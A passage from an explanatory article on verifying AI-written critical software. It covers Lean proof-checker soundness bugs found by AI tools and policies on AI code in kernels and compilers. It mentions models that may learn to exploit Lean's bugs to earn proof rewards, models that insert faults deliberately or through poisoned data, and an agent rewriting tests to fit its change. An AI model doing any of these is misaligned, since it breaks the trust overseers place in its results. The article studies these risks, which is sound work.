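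Kumar's proof is now one of the 97, so a test will fail if that bug returns to the official checker. The other checkers have to pass the same test, and metalean-fast still accepted the proof in November. The organizers particularly want more invalid proofs. This is a good way to use outsiders' work, because anyone who finds a bug in one checker gives every other project a test for it.

Twenty-seven of the 36 checkers accepted none of the invalid proofs, and the other nine accepted between one and six each. Even a perfect score shows only that a checker can handle known attacks. The official checker now rejects all 97 invalid proofs partly because its developers fixed the bugs that several of the tests came from. A checker can also make few errors because it attempts very little. For example, canonical-min wrongly accepted only two invalid proofs but declined to check 59.

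Six of the checkers in the results accept the same invalid proof, and their names suggest that they come from four projects. Running all six would protect users from that proof no better than running one of them.

AI agents may be making this problem worse. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, Claude Code wrote the entire checker in Vow, a new programming language designed for agents. The project describes the checker as sound by design on everything it accepts, but it accepts two of the invalid proofs, including one that five other checkers also accept. Using a new language and codebase did not prevent this shared error, though that doesn't show that the model caused it.

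A project that already waits for the official checker could run several others without much noticeable delay. The largest valid test is mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. By the Arena's measure of processor time, the official checker needs about 34 minutes for it, nanoda needs 16, and the fastest checker needs just over one.

### A bug outside the checker's core

The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. Its paper *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September, describes a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For a request for one byte at a position far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

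Lean lets a proof use the result of compiled code, which is much faster than doing a long calculation step by step. Trail of Bits used the logical definition to prove that the extracted string was empty, and the compiled code to prove that it wasn't. It then used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the editor displayed its usual blue check marks.

A Lean developer proposed a fix for a related memory fault about 90 minutes after the report, and the fix was in place within about three hours. Fixing the disagreement between the two versions of the function took five days.

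The official checker worked correctly in this case. Whenever a proof relies on compiled code, Lean records the result as an extra axiom, so the false proof listed one axiom more than the usual three. A user who looked at the list would have seen it, and comparator would have rejected the proof if the user allowed only the standard axioms. But someone who relied on the blue check marks would have had no warning. By using compiled code, they were also trusting Lean's compiler and its string functions, perhaps without realizing it.

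Bugs in third-party software can also make Lean unsound. In September, Lean's developers blocked builds with old versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in those versions could produce wrong results in rare cases. Reviewers would not have found these bugs by reading every line of Lean's official checker.

### Proving the checker correct

A more ambitious approach is to prove that the checker is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes the first steps toward this for Lean. The checker, lean4lean, is written in Lean, so its developers can state and prove theorems about it in the same system. By 2024 they had proved parts of it correct, and the work had exposed one soundness bug, which they fixed.

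The July failure was in the handling of nested types, which are among the last areas without a proof. Mario Carneiro and others are still working on them. An unfinished proof gives little protection if it leaves out the most complicated part. lean4lean had the same bug as the official checker because its code for nested types was translated from the official code.

The developers also need a precise account of what a correct Lean checker should accept, but for some unusual cases, including the Arena's 30 corner cases, nobody has written one. In several of these, the official checker rejects a proof that other checkers accept. The organizers count neither answer as wrong because they know of no way to use these cases to prove something false.

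Another option is to give the checker less to do. Paulson asked why features like Lean's built-in handling of new data types are all in the kernel. HOL Light, a proof checker for a simpler logic, does this work outside its kernel, which is only about 500 lines long. Breitner is working on a similar approach for Lean, using a tool that translates complicated types into simpler ones so that a simpler checker can examine them. The tool already rejects both exploits that OpenAI's agent produced.

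### A bet on the next false proof

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two practitioners, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether an AI-generated false proof will mislead experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass comparator and get the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers on the community's discussion site. It must then take them at least 48 hours to find the flaw, which could be in the theorem's statement or in Lean.

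AI companies train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, so a model may learn to exploit Lean's bugs instead of proving the theorem. Max, who has worked on formal methods for about eight years, expects this to happen. Max also points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found the bugs because researchers asked them to or because they were cheating in training.

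Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more bugs and cheating, but he thinks experts would catch a false proof quickly once they were suspicious. Exploits tend to fail when people examine them in an unusual way. For example, if someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the official checker. And because comparator exports a proof as data, experts can inspect it without running any of the attacker's code.

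Thomas's strongest argument is about small proofs, but he worries more about a small exploit hidden in a huge proof. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean. Reading 360 lines an hour for 20 hours a week, one person would need about 35 years to finish it. Experts would have to rely on automated searches for suspicious definitions, and those searches would have to detect a kind of exploit nobody had seen before.

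The bet also covers only proofs that experts choose to examine. Experts are immediately suspicious of a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but they usually welcome a proof that a compiler pass is correct, and few people would spend two days looking for a flaw in it.

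## Which components people should still design

Experts can't spend two days on every compiler pass, so projects have to choose which components get that much human attention. Nobody has run an experiment comparing trusted components that people designed with ones that models designed, so the evidence is the judgement of experienced engineers and researchers, some of whom sell related products. Their arguments can still be tested on a difficult case.

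### Writing, designing, reading and answering

Someone who wants people to stay in charge of kernels and compilers may mean that people should write the component, design it, read all of it, or be accountable for it when it fails. These claims often appear together, but each can hold without the others. In the Bun port, for example, agents wrote the code but kept a design that people had made. Conversely, a programmer who studies a model's solution and then types out their own version has written code that a model designed.

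### A patch that passes every test

Suppose a model writes a change to the kernel's memory manager that makes busy servers faster. The kernel hands out memory in blocks called pages. Each processor core keeps its own short list of the pages a program may use, because looking them up every time would be slow. Before the kernel gives one program's page to another program, it must make every core delete its old entry for that page.

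The patch saves time by sending these messages in batches. In one rare order of events, the second program gets the page before one core has dropped its entry. For a few microseconds, the first program can still read or change the second program's data. The patch passes every test because no test produces that order. Each line looks reasonable. To find the fault, a reviewer would have to know that the message must come before the page is reused, and check several files to see whether it always does.

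This example is invented, but large AI-assisted changes to the memory manager now exist. As recently as June 2025, Corbet (2025) wrote in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* that no stories were circulating about AI-written memory-management algorithms. LWN's *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets* has since described two large sets of AI-assisted patches from established, respected developers. Other developers received the two sets rather differently.

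### If a person answers for every change

One position is that no component needs special treatment as long as a person answers for every change. OpenSSL applies the same quality, legal and security standards to all contributions, however they were produced. A person must direct the work, review the output and be accountable for it. Linux takes much the same approach. Supporters of this position can argue that maintainers of trusted components already know which patches are dangerous and have always assumed that authors make mistakes.

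The team behind .NET, Microsoft's platform for running programs, also works this way. The .NET runtime includes a memory manager and a compiler. Stephen Toub writes in an account for Microsoft that the team keeps "full ownership for everything we ship". The coding agent can propose a change only when a person with maintainer rights requests it.

In the memory-manager case, whether the fault is caught depends on who signs. An expert who has worked through the order of events would catch it, but a submitter who trusted the tests would not. Maintainers could question that submitter, but they may not get an answer. Corbet describes a newcomer who sent many machine-generated patches to fill in the memory-management documentation, then never answered the reviewers' sharp questions. Maintainers can reject a patch if its author stops replying during review, but if the author stops replying after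 the merge, they have to answer for code that they may not understand either.

Accountability also has a legal side. OpenSSL (2026) found that AI-assisted code conflicted with its contributor agreement, which assumed the contributor was the author and could promise the work was original. Someone who takes responsibility for how the code behaves may still be unable to make that promise.

### Specifications and a separate checker

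De Moura would have people write specifications, while machines write the code and prove that it meets them. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, he adds that the proof checker must be open source, small enough to audit completely, and separate from the company that supplies the AI. A company that sold both the AI and the checker would be judging its own product. He considers this separation a security requirement.

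The separation is about who controls the checker, and outsiders can still test it. OpenAI's models found three of the faults in Lean that its developers fixed in September, but the developers decided what the checker should accept.

For the faulty patch, the specification might say that no program can reach a page once the kernel has given it to another. A proof has to cover every order of events, so no valid proof could exist for this patch. That is a better answer than any test or careful reading can give. But Linux has no such specification, and even the theorem about the much smaller xv6 doesn't rule out one program obtaining another's data. The specification would also have to include the fact that cores keep old entries. If its writers left that out, the checker could accept a proof that the patch is safe on a machine whose cores don't keep them.

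De Moura acknowledges that specifications involve values as well as logic. When memory runs out, for example, Linux may have to stop a program to free some. A proof can show that the kernel follows its rule for choosing which program to stop, but people have to decide whether the rule is good.

### Architecture and stewardship

Lattner thinks people should focus on architecture, meaning the choice of a system's parts and how they fit together, and on looking after the system over time. From his review of Anthropic's C compiler, he concludes that models are good at applying known designs when success is easy to measure, but that a new design has no test suite yet. He also argues that AI amplifies whatever structure a project already has, so projects need written explanations of their design.

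Toub's experience with .NET supports this. In October 2025, he assigned the agent more than 20 issues in one day, including one to treat certain odd search patterns as errors. The agent made a clean change and updated the tests to match. When Toub read the altered tests, he realized that they had recorded a deliberate decision to allow those patterns, and he closed the request. The team gave up on another task, switching to a Windows encryption library, after more than 20 commits. Toub concluded that the agent was excellent at well-specified changes and relatively poor at architecture. The agent was using Claude Sonnet 4 or 4.5 at the time, so newer models may well have narrowed that gap.

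Lattner's position helps with the memory manager if the rule about old entries is written down, because a model is then less likely to break the rule and a reviewer can check the patch against it. But someone still has to do the checking. Lattner expects engineers to understand AI-assisted work as deeply as work they wrote by hand, which for a patch like this means reading it closely. This requires much more of them than setting the architecture and checking the results with tests.

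### A trusted part that people can read

Dai Zovi advises shrinking the trusted computing base because AI makes an oversized one more dangerous. The blog Unmitigated Risk develops this idea and recommends making each component so small that "one person can characterize it in a sitting". It also calls for proof that the small component is the one running, since an attacker could replace it with a lookalike.

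At 360 lines an hour, a reviewer can read about 1,440 lines in a four-hour sitting. HOL Light's 500-line proof kernel fits easily within that. The xv6 kernel, with 6,657 lines, would take more than 18 hours, and Linux's memory manager is far larger.

Linux's developers could instead divide its memory manager into two parts. One would decide which pages to take back when memory runs short, and the other, much smaller, would move pages between programs. A model could write the first part with little danger to security, because a bad choice would mostly slow the computer down. People would design and read the second part, which is where the faulty patch would fall. Dividing the memory manager now would be hard, because it would require a large and risky change to the code the division was meant to protect.

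Others recommend similar divisions. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* describes a model with a verified core and a sandboxed edge. Fowler (2025), in *The Gradient of Trust*, suggests building as much as possible from small functions with no hidden state, which are easy to trust no matter who wrote them. Fowler says the remaining messy code should be small, and its failures should do little damage and be easy to notice and reverse. The failure in the memory-manager case has none of these properties, so this part of the advice works better for ordinary software.

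### Sorting code by the harm it can do

Some engineers sort code by how much harm it could do, as the safety standards for aircraft and cars do. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, Osmani (2026) argues that people can't realistically read all the code agents now produce, so they should concentrate on the riskiest parts. Osmani is mainly discussing web applications, and says most of this work isn't building rockets.

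An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives a more exact scheme with two tiers. People read every line of code that handles security, money, permissions or destructive changes to data. For low-risk code, they review only the design. Three questions sort the changes:

1. Does the change directly control access, money or the integrity of data?
2. Could a bug stop the service for more than 15 minutes?
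3. Can the team undo the change without manual work?

The article treats a yes to any question as a sign of high risk, but for the third question the intended sign must be a no. The 15-minute figure is only a starting point. A trading system might tolerate one minute, and a program that runs overnight might tolerate 16 hours.

The first question alone puts the memory-manager patch in the top tier. Somebody will therefore read it, but they may still miss the fault, and undoing the patch later wouldn't recover any data that had leaked. The scheme is more useful for deciding what people can safely skip.

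LeadDev's *We're on call for code nobody wrote* (2026) rejects the top tier. It advises teams to stop requiring human understanding before release and to invest instead in detecting failures and limiting the damage. This is reasonable for a web service that a team can restart, but it fails for the faulty patch because the leak causes no detectable failure and the tools for limiting damage rely on the memory manager to keep programs apart.

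### Keeping AI-written code out

Rust's compiler has the clearest rule against AI-written code in critical parts. Linux, LLVM and GCC don't set stricter rules for such parts than for other code. In 2026, five Rust teams adopted the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, which allows contributors to submit AI-written code only if it is extremely unlikely to harm soundness, the guarantee that code the compiler accepts as safe can't corrupt memory. AI-written code is probably acceptable in internal tools but probably not in the system that checks how types behave. The policy's reason is that models are very good at producing plausible-looking code and "soundness is hard to test".

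A companion guide, the Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs*, has a simpler criterion for doubtful cases, which is that reviewers should refuse AI-written code in parts of the compiler "where wrong code does not look wrong". Under the Rust Project's *Writing LLM-created code*, contributors must also write their own safety comments, which explain why an unsafe block is safe.

Nelson (2026) argues in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that the code is in some ways the least important part of a change. The Rust project needs people who understand what the code does and have thought about how it should develop. The policy is meant to preserve that understanding, "not just artifacts that mechanically do the right thing."

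The Rust Project's *Agent instructions* state that forbidden work remains unacceptable even if it passes tests, has a willing reviewer or is later edited by a human. When a task affects soundness, an agent may write tests but nothing else, and must then stop. If Linux had the same rules, maintainers would refuse the memory-manager patch however many tests it passed.

Rust's rule has two gaps. Members of the Rust organization are exempt from the restriction on critical code, though the policy strongly discourages them from using the exemption. Respected developers like those in LWN's article could still submit such a patch. The policy also lets people ask a model for possible solutions, learn from them and write their own version from scratch. Someone could reproduce the faulty order of events that way, even if they wrote all the code themselves. The rule therefore mainly restricts who writes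 the code, and a model can still influence the design.

Some organizations go further and exclude AI-written code everywhere. NLnet Labs' *LLM Policy* (2026) requires people to write all code and documentation, except for suggested fixes in bug reports. Linux's memory-management developers have considered limiting LLM-generated content in their documentation. In April 2026, Hildenbrand's *docs/mm* proposed adding a note that they were not looking for such content there.

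### The Computing Community Consortium workshop

In August 2026 the Computing Community Consortium, a US group that plans computing research, published *Beyond Code*, the conclusions of a workshop on trustworthy software. In it, Burns, Elbaum and colleagues (2026) expect people to move from writing code to setting requirements, writing specifications and directing agents. They do not reserve any component for human design.

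They have four main worries about human review:

- Models produce code faster than people can audit it, and tired reviewers miss subtle faults.
- Agents can write large test suites that run most of the code but confirm the wrong behavior.
- The reasons for design decisions disappear when nobody made the decisions, so later teams can't maintain the code.
- If everyone relies on one dominant model, everyone has the same blind spots.

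They recommend new models that produce formal proofs along with code, and records of how the requirements led to each design choice. They also suggest writing code with one model and using different ones to attack and test it. With a record of why the messages went out in batches, a reviewer of the memory-manager patch would at least know where to look.

The workshop's conclusions are the shared opinion of experts from several fields rather than a new measurement. Burns and colleagues' account was partly out of date when published. It describes AI use as mostly limited to small pieces of code under human supervision, but agents had ported Bun three months earlier. Their claim that there is too much code for people to audit is convincing for a whole codebase, but people can still read a component of a few thousand lines.

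### Human-written cores also have bugs

One objection to human design is that people make serious mistakes too. OpenSSL reports that AI models found many of the vulnerabilities it recently fixed, and people wrote most of that library before the models existed. Experts also missed faults for years in proof checkers, which are far smaller.

Toub's figures don't show that the agent's changes were worse. By March 2026 the .NET team had reversed 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). At the rate for other changes, it would have reversed about four of the agent's, and a difference of about one change means little. The agent also had easier tasks, and about two thirds of the lines it added were tests. A team can reverse a change only after noticing something wrong with it, so faults like the one in the memory-manager patch wouldn't appear in either figure.

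This objection refutes the claim that code is safe because a person wrote it. It is weaker against Nelson's argument that the project needs people who understand the code well enough to repair it. The objection is also a good reason to use AI reviewers on human-designed components, which Rust's policy allows.

### Losing the skill to audit

People may become worse at judging code if they stop writing it. Osmani, the project's owner, approved and merged a feature that an agent had written, then returned a few days later to adjust it and couldn't explain how it worked.

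Another O'Reilly article, by an employee of the software company Redpanda, cites measurements of how using AI affects people's skills. Engineers who learned a new tool with AI help scored 17% lower on a test of understanding than those who coded by hand, with the largest gap in debugging. Doctors who had routinely used AI to find growths in the bowel became worse at finding them without it, and the share of examinations in which they found growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in three months.

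This evidence is thin. One study measured test scores, not performance at work. The medical study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. Neither study involved experts auditing a kernel, but the results fit Agarwal and colleagues' theory that skimming code makes people worse reviewers.

Reserving some components for people would give experts regular practice, but it wouldn't train their successors. Newcomers usually learn on simple, low-risk code, which most of these schemes assign to AI. LLVM bans the use of AI on issues meant for beginners, which addresses the training problem more directly than any rule about critical code. Rust also requires newcomers to find a willing reviewer before they submit AI-written code.

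### Trusting the supplier

A model could also introduce faults on purpose, or because someone poisoned its training data. In a draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) points out that a model's users have to trust the company that provides it. A model that runs on the user's own computer is somewhat safer, but it may still behave maliciously if an untrusted party trained it.

This is a better reason for de Moura's separation than the conflict of interest, because it applies even if the company is honest. It also applies to reviewers, not only to proof checkers. The Rust Project advises against using the model that produced a change as its only reviewer. For a trusted component, the second model should preferably come from another company, since two models from one company may have the same problem.

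Keeping models out of a component removes one possible source of deliberate faults, but people can also insert them, as the back door in xz-utils showed. A component written only by people therefore still needs independent review.

### Features that favor human design

The case for human design is strongest when no lower layer can limit the damage a component does. A sandbox can contain a faulty image viewer but not a faulty kernel, because the sandbox itself depends on the kernel. The case is also stronger when faults leave no visible sign, because tests and monitoring then can't make up for a poor design.

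Human design also matters when a component lacks a precise specification, because the maintainers may be the only people who know what the code must do. When people have agreed on a precise specification and a checker can enforce it, as with CompCert's optimization passes, a model can design the component's internals without much risk. Human design also matters more when a decision is hard to reverse. A team can replace a slow function in a day, but it may have to support an interface for decades once thousands of programs rely on it.

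The code that moves pages between programs has the first three features, while the code that chooses which pages to take back mostly lacks the first. So people may need to design some parts of a component but not others.

The experts disagree about what people must do inside that boundary:

| Position | Write it? | Design it? | Read all of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person answers for every change | No | Must direct the work | Yes |
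| Specifications and a separate checker | No | Yes, through the specification | Only the specification and checker |
| Architecture and stewardship | No | Yes | Must understand it |
| A small trusted part | Not addressed | Must keep it small | Yes |
| Tiers by harm | No | Yes | Only the riskiest parts |
| No AI-written critical code | Yes | A model may suggest solutions | Yes |

None of them argues that a model can take responsibility in place of a person. Better models would settle some of the other disagreements but not all. Lattner's and Toub's arguments weaken as models improve, because they rest partly on models being poor at architecture. De Moura's becomes stronger, because better models make proofs easier to produce. Nelson's hardly changes, since a perfect patch that nobody understands would still leave the project without anyone who can decide what to do next.
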